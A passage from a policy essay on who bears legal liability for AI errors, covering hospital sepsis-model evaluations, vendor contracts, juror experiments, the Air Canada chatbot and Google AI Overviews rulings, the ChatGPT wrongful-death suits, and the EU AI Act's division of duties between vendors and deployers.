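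In a study published in 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

- The AUC was 0.63.
- The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%.
- It raised alerts for 6,971 stays (18%), and only about 12% of those patients had sepsis.
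- It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

That last figure matters most to a buyer, because a hospital gains little from an alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating.

Epic's figures were based on a different definition of sepsis from the one the researchers used, according to Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, who is quoted in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes, which vary from hospital to hospital, and had counted sepsis as beginning when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00, and the score jumps at 10:15, a test that counts this as a correct prediction credits the model for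 repeating the doctor's suspicion. A later study of 77,000 patients, described in University of Michigan (2024), found the same timing problem.

A hospital could have discovered that the model missed most sepsis cases by checking about 2,300 stays, far fewer than Michigan's 38,455. At Michigan's rate, 2,300 stays would include about 150 sepsis cases. If a model catches 33% of cases, 95 of 100 tests of that size would show a catch rate between roughly 25% and 41%. Deciding which patients really had sepsis and when it began was harder, and takes clinicians and data analysts.

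Many hospitals don't evaluate their predictive models for accuracy or bias. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Richer hospitals were more likely to do so, while poorer ones tended to buy models off the shelf. ASTP (2025), the federal office for health technology, reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI by 2024. Most evaluated some of their models by then, but fewer evaluated most or all of them.

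One reason may be that malpractice law gives hospitals a weak incentive to test a warning system. If doctors overlook a patient with sepsis and the system also fails to flag the case, the patient sues over the doctors' mistake. The hospital would have faced the same lawsuit without the system, so a useless one adds little to its legal costs. A better system would prevent some lawsuits, but the hospital has to know that one exists.

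The model could be useful despite its poor score at Michigan. A 2021 study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, found that Epic's warnings led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes (Siwicki, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*). MetroHealth sent the warnings to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. A hospital's response to an alert may matter as much as the alert's accuracy.

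### What happened to Epic's product

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Evidence of poor performance led to a better product, as supporters of buyer liability hope it will. But academics produced and published that evidence, and STAT describes Epic as responding to criticism. Nothing suggests that hospitals worried about lawsuits forced the change.

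Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It beat the old version at every site. The old version's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. To compare sites fairly, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

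| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with alerts who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because they began in the first hour, before a blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, roughly matched the independent result this time. A hospital relying on them could still choose the wrong threshold. If Michigan copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients whom a threshold of 14 catches. Only the hospital can choose the right threshold for its own patients, which is a good reason to leave it some of the liability.

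Even an accurately reported AUC depends on how the tester counts scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 with every score counted separately. A nurse sees the current score and doesn't know whether a higher one will follow, so the lower figure may be closer to the nurse's experience. A buyer who asks for the AUC without asking how it was calculated could receive either number.

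Buyers don't always act on a problem once they learn about it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Some may have good reasons for not switching, such as the work involved. Still, they kept a product after serious criticism, as most of Evolv's school customers did, even though hospitals have far more expertise than schools.

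### An error rate that no hospital could check

The sepsis model failed often enough for one hospital to notice. Pieces Technologies, which settled with Texas in 2024, had claimed that its product made fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries. Errors at that rate would be too rare for one hospital to notice.

Testing the claim would mean checking about 300,000 summaries. At five minutes each, that would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Pieces was better placed to test it, having generated over 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare. Even if the claim was true, up to 54 of these could have contained a severe error.

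Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% as well as the "severe" rate below 1 in 100,000, according to Healthcare Dive. The two limits are equal. A hospital couldn't interpret either rate without knowing what made an error critical or severe, and who had decided.

Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to define its metrics clearly in its advertising, as Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that Pieces could instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. An audit would help hospitals more, since clearly defining a one-in-100,000 error doesn't make it easier to count, but Texas left the choice to the company.

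The agreement lasts five years, though the attorney general can release Pieces after one, according to HIPAA Journal. Pieces maintains that its rate was accurate, so the true figure remains in dispute. Attorney General Ken Paxton also placed some responsibility on buyers, saying in a statement quoted by Legal Newsline that hospitals "must consider whether AI products are appropriate" and train their staff accordingly. The demand for training is reasonable, but even careful hospitals could not have discovered a false claim of this kind by themselves.

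### Contracts that return the cost to the hospital

A hospital that pays for a vendor's error can try to recover the money under its contract. Epstein Becker Green's *Essential Checklist*, a guide from a law firm that advises hospitals, reports that most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any warranty that their output is accurate. Hospitals therefore get much the same terms on accuracy as Rite Aid did.

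A contract can also cap what the vendor owes. Suppose a hospital pays $200,000 a year for a tool, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If an error in the tool costs the hospital $2 million, it can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor. The checklist recommends a cap "aligned with clinical risk profile rather than standard software terms". For a tumour detector, that would mean a cap closer to the size of a malpractice award.

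Mello and Guha suggest using indemnities to make developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors from misuse or poor installation, so that each pays for the errors it can prevent. But a vendor may ask its customer to indemnify it. If the customer agrees, it pays even when a patient wins a lawsuit against the vendor. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, targeted vendors' indemnification clauses in a framework it published in October 2026.

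An indemnity for output errors is worth little if nobody can prove that the output was wrong. A patient's lawyer may need to know what the program displayed, which version was running and what data it had received. Sommers Schwartz's *AI Misdiagnoses* (2026), from a firm that represents patients, lists the algorithm's outputs and the vendor's documentation as evidence alongside the medical record. The vendor may be the only one with the version history. The AMA warns that a program can make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and that the doctor may be unable to check what data it used.

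The hospital can ask for these records before it signs. The checklist calls for access to performance data, a procedure for investigating incidents, and the right to approve major changes to the algorithm. It also says few agreements contain proper monitoring requirements. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to insist that the developer carry enough insurance and that disclaimers in its terms of use not apply.

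In 2024, Mello and Guha thought hospitals could win such terms because many AI companies were competing for their business. A start-up that needs its first customers might plausibly agree, but the company that already runs the hospital's records is less likely to. Large AI companies don't seem eager to take on the risk either. In October 2026, Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and answer for them. Even with better terms, patients could still bring claims against the hospital. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah argues that hospitals can't pay their vendors to take over their responsibility.

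### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Most malpractice claims settle, so few real juries have considered medical AI. Researchers have instead asked members of the public to judge invented cases.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When AI wasn't mentioned, about 56% of participants sided with the patient. The share was 50% when an AI program had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the program had flagged it but the radiologist disagreed. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the other case, a missed lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer.

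These percentages don't account for the mistakes the program prevents, so they may lead a hospital to overestimate the risk of buying AI. Suppose a radiologist working without AI would miss 100 brain bleeds, each miss leads to a lawsuit, and the chance of losing each lawsuit equals the share of jurors who sided with the patient. The radiologist would lose 56 of the lawsuits. Suppose the program would flag 80 of the 100 bleeds.

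| How the radiologist responds to the 80 flags | Bleeds still missed | Lawsuits lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on half | 60 | 39 |
| Acts on one in ten | 92 | 62 |

On these assumptions, AI lowers the hospital's liability if radiologists act on at least about a fifth of its correct flags. A hospital whose staff ignore nearly all of them would face less liability without the AI.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by agreeing with every flag and ordering another scan, even when they think the program is wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment, worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which puts patients through extra tests and anxiety.

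A second experiment by the same group suggests a better defence. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people judged a radiologist who had overlooked a bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the flag. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions. If real jurors think this way, hospitals have a reason to pay for a second reading, but also a reason to record second readings that were not done carefully.

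Telling jurors about AI's errors helped doctors too. When both the radiologist and the program had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from a half to a third if they were told how often the program wrongly cleared a scan. This gives hospitals a reason to demand measured error rates from vendors, so that the hospitals' lawyers can show them to a jury. However, a very high error rate could hurt the hospital by suggesting that it shouldn't have bought the program.

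*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice protects doctors who follow it. Participants considered the case of a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The 1,202 Americans in the final sample gave these average ratings.

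| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. In Germany, 248 physicians also rated a doctor who rejected the AI's standard advice below one who accepted it. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts in malpractice cases.

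These results weaken the fear that malpractice law will stop doctors from using AI. If anything, jurors seem likely to push doctors towards following its advice, which helps vendors of both good and bad tools. The experiments cover only a few invented cases, and Tacconelli and colleagues point out that their experiment does not address whether a hospital should adopt the tool at all.

Jurors may also be slow to blame anyone but the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently regarded physicians as more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws that protect doctors who use AI products as intended. It wants vendors, or health systems that require a product's use, to answer for the harm. The AMA has an obvious interest in the outcome. Its argument is strongest for doctors whose employers make them use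 a tool.

### What federal rules ask of hospitals and vendors

A federal rule finalised by the health department bans discrimination through clinical algorithms under Section 1557, the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act. According to AMA guidance, the rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from the tools they use, including AI.

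This resembles a negligence standard, because a doctor who made a reasonable effort complies even if some bias remains. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* calls the final rule much more permissive than the first proposal but objects that it still creates new liability for doctors. The duty makes more sense for hospitals than for the doctors they employ, because a hospital with enough records can measure whether a model works worse for one group of patients, while a single doctor hardly can. Even so, fewer than half of the hospitals in the Minnesota study were doing so.

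A companion rule makes the duty easier to meet by requiring developers of electronic health records to give users certain information about the AI in their systems. This is a sensible division of work, since the vendor discloses what it knows and the provider checks for local problems. The rules' effect depends on enforcement, because a hospital that never checks for bias is unlikely to report that failure.

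The FDA can stop a vendor from selling an unsafe medical device, but much clinical software falls outside its control. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some programs that advise professionals, if the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, so the FDA regulates a program that looks for tumours in scans. A program that recommends a treatment from a patient's written records may be exempt.

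Like the HeartWise decision, the exemption rests on the assumption that a doctor can examine a program's reasoning and catch a mistake. That is realistic when the program cites a dosing guideline, but much less so when it produces a risk score from hundreds of measurements.

In November 2026 the FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Hospitals struggle to find flaws in opaque systems, so they generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance after the sale. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid imposing monitoring duties that ignore a product's risk.

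### Laboratories, auditors and insurers

An outside party could do much of the checking for all hospitals. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study said health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models. But it also warned of "insurmountable barriers" to local testing as models become more complex, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Developers would then bear more of the burden of publishing how their models perform.

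The four-system test of Epic's new model shows how a shared laboratory could work. Each site ran the same analysis on its own patients, and the researchers combined the results without exchanging patient data. Hundreds of other hospitals can now use the findings instead of repeating the whole study. The test also shows that relying on volunteers can take too long. Its results appeared in February 2026, about four years after Epic released the model and long after hospitals had bought it.

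A certificate could arrive sooner if vendors had to get one before selling. The audit option in the Pieces settlement is a small step in this direction, but an auditor that the vendor chooses and pays may be too lenient, as Evolv's test report showed. A certifier could establish that the product works in several places, but each hospital would still need a short local test to choose its settings, because the right threshold varies between hospitals.

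Insurers have a stronger financial reason to find bad products, because they pay for the injuries. They are also exposed to more errors. If a tool makes an error in one of every 100,000 summaries, an insurer covering 100 hospitals that each produce 50,000 summaries a year would be exposed to about 50 errors a year. The insurer could charge lower premiums to hospitals that use tested tools. But it learns only about errors that lead to claims, often years later, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

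There is little public evidence on whether malpractice insurers raise or lower premiums for AI use, or exclude it from coverage. At least one AI company, Doctronic, has obtained malpractice insurance. It is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, and Anderson sees its coverage as a possible sign that technology companies will accept some shared liability. The AMA wants the law to require adequate insurance from every company that sells clinical AI. This would help patients whose injuries cost more than a start-up could pay, but it would make products safer only if insurers tested them or charged more to vendors with worse records.

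## Chatbots that mislead the public, and the defence that users can check

Someone asking a company's chatbot about a refund is much less able to check its output than a hospital with statisticians or a lawyer who knows how to look up a citation. They also have little reason to think the answer needs checking. Companies have still argued in court that users should have checked, or should not have used the product as they did.

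### Air Canada's refund policy

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot wrote that the airline had reduced bereavement fares and that customers who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of buying the ticket. The words "bereavement fares" linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

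Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure, that the correct rule was on another page of its site, and that its contract terms excluded the claim. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which applies when a seller carelessly gives a customer false information, and the customer reasonably relies on it and loses money. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, so Air Canada was as responsible for it as for any other page. The airline could not explain why its "Bereavement travel" page deserved more trust than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its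 site against another. Its contract defence failed because it never produced the contract, so an airline that did produce one might do better.

The award was 650.88 Canadian dollars, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two of the decision's sums are each out by $10, so Moffatt should have received $20 more.)

Lawyers shouldn't read too much into the decision. In his paper *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level ruling that analysed the problem rather superficially. The chatbot may not have been generative AI, since Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how it worked and the conversation took place before ChatGPT was released.

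Moffatt claimed only against Air Canada, and the decision does not mention a supplier. If an outside vendor supplied the chatbot, that vendor paid nothing unless its contract with the airline required it to. That seems right in this case, because Air Canada set the refund rules and could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot about them.

The award was too small to give the airline much reason to do so. If the same answer had cost 1,000 customers $650 each and ten of them had brought claims, Air Canada would have paid about $8,000 for $650,000 of harm. The bad publicity probably cost it more. In February 2023, long before the airline lost, a representative had already admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

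### Google's AI Overviews and two publishers

Google often shows an AI Overview, a short answer written by AI, with its search results. In January 2026 an overview falsely connected two related Munich publishers with scams. The judgment, LG München I (2026), describes a search for Verlagshaus24, a publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "yes" and linked the shop to subscription traps and to companies with which the publishers had no connection. It also included advice for readers who received a demand for payment. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

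The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, first by email and then through Google's online form. A search eight days later still produced a similar overview. On 24 February Google asked them for more information.

In court, Google argued that it was only showing information from other websites, as a search engine does. It said the links made this clear to sensible users, who could follow them to check the overview. At the hearing, Google's lawyers added that users generally know they have to check, because nobody should blindly trust AI-generated information.

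The Munich Regional Court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026, and gave several reasons for rejecting this defence.

- The overview made claims that were in none of the linked pages, so it was Google's own statement and not a list of other people's.
- A company normally remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the headline.
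- The overview was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to check it.
- If everyone knew that they had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

The last reason is the most damaging to companies that sell convenience, because an AI answer saves time only if the reader doesn't repeat the research. A company that tells a court users should check everything is also saying that its product saves them little time.

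The court also considered who could prevent the harm. Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, and only Google controlled the algorithm. Because the source websites had not made the false claims, the publishers could not sue them and might have had no remedy if Google were not liable.

The defence has a further weakness in this case, because the person who could check was not the person harmed. A searcher who reads that a shop is a scam can buy from a competitor and loses almost nothing if the warning was false, while the shop loses the sale. Even a searcher who knows that AI makes mistakes may find it easier to avoid the shop than to investigate it.

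The judgment orders Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It does not award damages. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported that the ruling was not yet final and that Google said it would appeal.

The decision is also narrower than some of the reaction suggested. The court said that Google's duty to check an overview might begin only when somebody reports a possible error. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had reported the errors in this case. Such a duty would cost Google much less than liability for every false overview from the moment it appears.

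### Treating an AI system as its deployer's agent

*AI and Liability*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), defends the Munich ruling on the principle that the law should treat an AI system as the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their mistakes, and a company whose representative signs a contract has to honour it. If using AI removed that responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software, which would be cheaper and would protect them from lawsuits.

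Schneier and Sanders also cite *Moffatt*, but they attribute to Air Canada the argument that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". Rivers used that phrase to describe what the airline's position amounted to. He did not need the idea of agency to reject that position, because he treated the chatbot as part of the website.

The principle works well for an airline's chatbot, because the airline knows its own policies and chooses to let software explain them. It works less well for a weaker deployer, such as a small shop that adds a chatbot to its website, which can't retrain the underlying model and may be unable to pay for a serious error. An employer can interview, train and supervise a new employee, and can ask what a careful person would have said in the employee's place. A shop owner can do much less of this with a model that is usually right but occasionally makes something up.

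The deployer may also be the consumer. Schneier and Sanders discuss a partnership between Visa and OpenAI to build personal AI agents that make purchases for people, and ask whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something the customer doesn't want. But if the AI buys on the customer's behalf, an ordinary reading of agency law would make the customer its principal, and the customer would have to pay. The principle stops a company from blaming its AI, but it doesn't settle whose agent the AI is. A court or legislature still has to ask who could have prevented the error.

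Schneier and Sanders accept that the Munich ruling could be devastating for AI Overviews if it holds. They cite tests that found mistakes in about 10% of overviews and more than 5 trillion Google searches a year, and calculate that Google produces 16,000 false summaries every second. That figure is too high because it assumes every search produces an overview. Most mistakes harm nobody, as they acknowledge, but some are very serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario because an AI summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

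### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reported that his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, alleging wrongful death, design defects and a failure to warn of the chatbot's risks.

OpenAI filed its answer that November. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called his death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before using it.

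In a passage of its answer quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI also attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT." OpenAI's terms prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm, according to PolitiFact. Under the terms, users also should not rely on its output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to Carrier Management (2025).

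If a jury finds that ChatGPT did not contribute to the death, OpenAI should win whether or not the user broke its terms of use. The misuse defence matters only if the jury finds that ChatGPT did contribute, and in that case the defence looks weak. A person in a suicidal crisis is among the least likely to be stopped by a clause in the terms. The clause also suggests that OpenAI expected some users to have conversations about suicide, which makes it harder to call the use unforeseeable.

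The referrals are a better argument, because they appeared in the conversation when he might have acted on them. They could also help his parents, because if the software detected the danger more than 100 times, a jury may ask why the conversations continued. Tesla's record of George McGee's lockouts raised a similar question about Autopilot. After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for when a teenager may be in distress, which only the vendor could have added.

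No case has reached a verdict on these arguments. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, and the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. As of 1 December, 33 coordinated lawsuits were pending, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

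A central dispute in these cases is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families say OpenAI's design choices put emotional intimacy ahead of safety and are product defects. If OpenAI wins this point, the families can still argue negligence.

Two newer lawsuits test the clause about relying on ChatGPT's output more directly, because they concern advice that was allegedly wrong. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a claim by the parents of a woman who died after the chatbot allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication. OpenAI can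 argue that both users should have asked a doctor. The plaintiffs can reply that giving people detailed, personal medical advice encourages them to follow it, whatever ChatGPT's terms say.

### Whether warnings make people check

After *Moffatt*, an article in Business Law Today advised companies to warn consumers about the limits of their AI tools. Such warnings may help a company in court, but they prevent harm only if they change what people do.

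The cases give reason to doubt that a line of small print under a chat window changes what users do, because stronger warnings have failed. McGee kept driving in the same way despite repeated Autopilot lockouts, and lawyers went on filing invented citations for years after *Mata*. Raine continued his conversations after more than 100 referrals, if OpenAI's count is right.

But such cases can't show how well warnings work in general, because people who heed a warning rarely end up in court. An experiment could measure this by giving two groups the same answers, some of them false, showing the warning to only one group, and comparing how many errors each group caught. The Munich court had no such measurement when it considered Google's argument that users can check the answers, and relied on earlier rulings about people who read only headlines.

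A general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" is also likely to do little, because it applies equally to every answer and so does not help a reader decide which ones to check. If one answer in ten is wrong, a reader who checks them all will usually find no error and will probably soon stop checking.

The company's other statements can also weaken the warning. In court, Google argued that users know AI is unreliable. After it lost, a spokesperson said the company invested heavily to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information." Both statements can be true, but the second gives people a reason not to check. A confident "yes" at the start of an answer and a product name like "Autopilot" do the same.

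Users who try to check can still fail to find the error. Moffatt called Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask how large the bereavement discount would be. The representative gave an approximate fare, and there is no evidence that they mentioned the rule against applying later.

### When a warning should move liability

A warning should move some of the liability to the user if it identifies a particular risk, the user can easily avoid that risk, and the user will bear the loss. Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had replied that it could not confirm refund rules and that customers should read the linked policy before booking. A customer who ignored that warning would have a much weaker claim. Moffatt, the customer in the actual case, had also telephoned the airline, so he would probably have read the policy.

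A warning that AI makes mistakes should not protect the company when the harmed person never saw it, as with the publishers in Munich. A third party should not have to bear the loss just because the searcher accepted Google's terms or knew that AI makes mistakes. A general warning also should not excuse a company that could easily have corrected the error. If 10,000 customers each spent five minutes checking an airline's refund policy, they would spend about 833 hours checking for an error that one employee could correct in an afternoon.

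Checking can still be worth a user's time. If a chatbot gives wrong refund advice 2% of the time and a mistake costs $650, the expected loss is $13, which most people would spend five minutes to avoid. Users generally don't know the error rate, but the company could tell them. A warning such as "about one in 50 of our answers on refunds is wrong" would give customers a reason to check and the airline a reason to improve its chatbot before publishing the figure.

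Courts can also divide the loss. In the Card Sound Road case, the injured people were bystanders, and the jury split the fault between Tesla and the careless driver. When the careless user is the person harmed, courts in many places can reduce the damages without excusing the company. A user who ignored a clear and specific warning might receive half the usual damages, which would give both sides a reason to take care.

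Even divided liability can harm the public, because a company that has to pay for wrong answers may stop answering questions about medicine or law, including for people who can't afford a doctor or lawyer and would have been better off with an imperfect answer. This is a good reason not to make vendors pay for every error in a free general-purpose chatbot, but a much weaker defence for an airline whose chatbot was explaining the airline's own ticket prices.

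## How lawmakers divide responsibility for high-stakes AI

Most of the courts and regulators in these cases applied laws older than the products. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States are now writing rules for AI itself, and two products show how much those rules differ: the scan-reading program that missed a man's lung cancer, and a hiring tool that ranks job applicants over 50 too low, though nobody intended it to.

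### Separate duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets separate duties for vendors, which it calls providers, and buyers, which it calls deployers. Like Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, it is meant to settle who must do what before anyone gets hurt. Its heaviest duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools and many AI medical devices. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to any vendor that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the vendor is based.

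For the hiring tool, Article 26 sets most of the employer's duties and other articles set the vendor's.

| The vendor must | The employer must |
| --- | --- |
| Assess and reduce the tool's risks | Follow the instructions for use |
| Examine the training data for bias | Make sure that the data it enters suits the purpose |
| Measure accuracy and state it in the instructions | Monitor the tool and report risks to the vendor |
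| Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Assign trained staff with the authority to oversee it |
| Make the tool keep logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
| Track performance after the sale | Tell workers and applicants about the tool |

This division mostly follows what buyers and vendors can each see and control. Rite Aid let staff add blurry photographs against its vendor's advice, which would probably have broken the buyer's duties. The accuracy rule would give buyers a figure that regulators can hold the vendor to. But the vendor of a hiring tool normally assesses its own compliance, so the employer may receive a figure that nobody independent has checked. A high-risk medical device, by contrast, needs approval from an outside body.

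A buyer can also acquire the vendor's duties. Under Article 25, this happens if an employer does one of three things:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk tool that is already on sale.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk tool.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer could easily turn a general-purpose chatbot into a high-risk system by accident, for example if its staff start using it to rank CVs. The employer then has to assess the risks, measure the accuracy and write the documentation. The chatbot's maker normally has to help, unless it clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. It makes sense to hold the employer responsible, because only the employer knew about the new purpose. But an HR department can hardly document the training data of a model it didn't build. A careful employer would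 buy a dedicated tool from a vendor that accepts the duties, so the rule could help such vendors win business.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators can fine the vendor of an AI hiring tool, or an employer that uses it, up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision, but the Act provides no compensation.

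These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. According to Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. National Law Review puts employment tools in the first group and medical devices in the second. It will therefore be years before anyone can tell whether published accuracy figures change what employers and hospitals buy.

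### What the patient can claim in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, governs compensation for harm caused by defective products that go on the market after 8 December 2026. If a vendor put a scan-reading program on the market on or before that date, the 1985 directive still applies. The revised directive lists software as a product, while American courts still disagree about whether it is one.

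The patient has to prove that the program was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. When a product's whole purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also take into account any failure to do so. Nobody expects the program to find every tumour, so courts will have to decide how strongly one missed tumour suggests a defect.

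Patients suing over software in the United States have struggled to show how an opaque program went wrong. The directive makes this kind of proof easier in several ways.

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results.
2. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective.
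3. The court also presumes a defect if the program broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
4. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The vendor can rebut each presumption. The safety-rule presumption connects the two laws, because a breach of the AI Act could help the patient prove a defect. But the Act's main duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, so until then the patient would have to rely on the older device rules.

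The vendor can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. If errors by both the program and the radiologist cause the patient a €500,000 loss, he can claim the full amount from the vendor, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. HeartWise, the American vendor whose licence left final decisions to physicians, would have had little protection from that term in Europe. A court can reduce the award if the patient was also at fault, for instance by ignoring a letter asking him to return for another scan.

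No contract can exclude or limit the vendor's liability to the patient. Businesses can still agree among themselves who bears the cost, so a powerful vendor might persuade a hospital to reimburse it. The patient would get his money, but the vendor would have less reason to improve the program.

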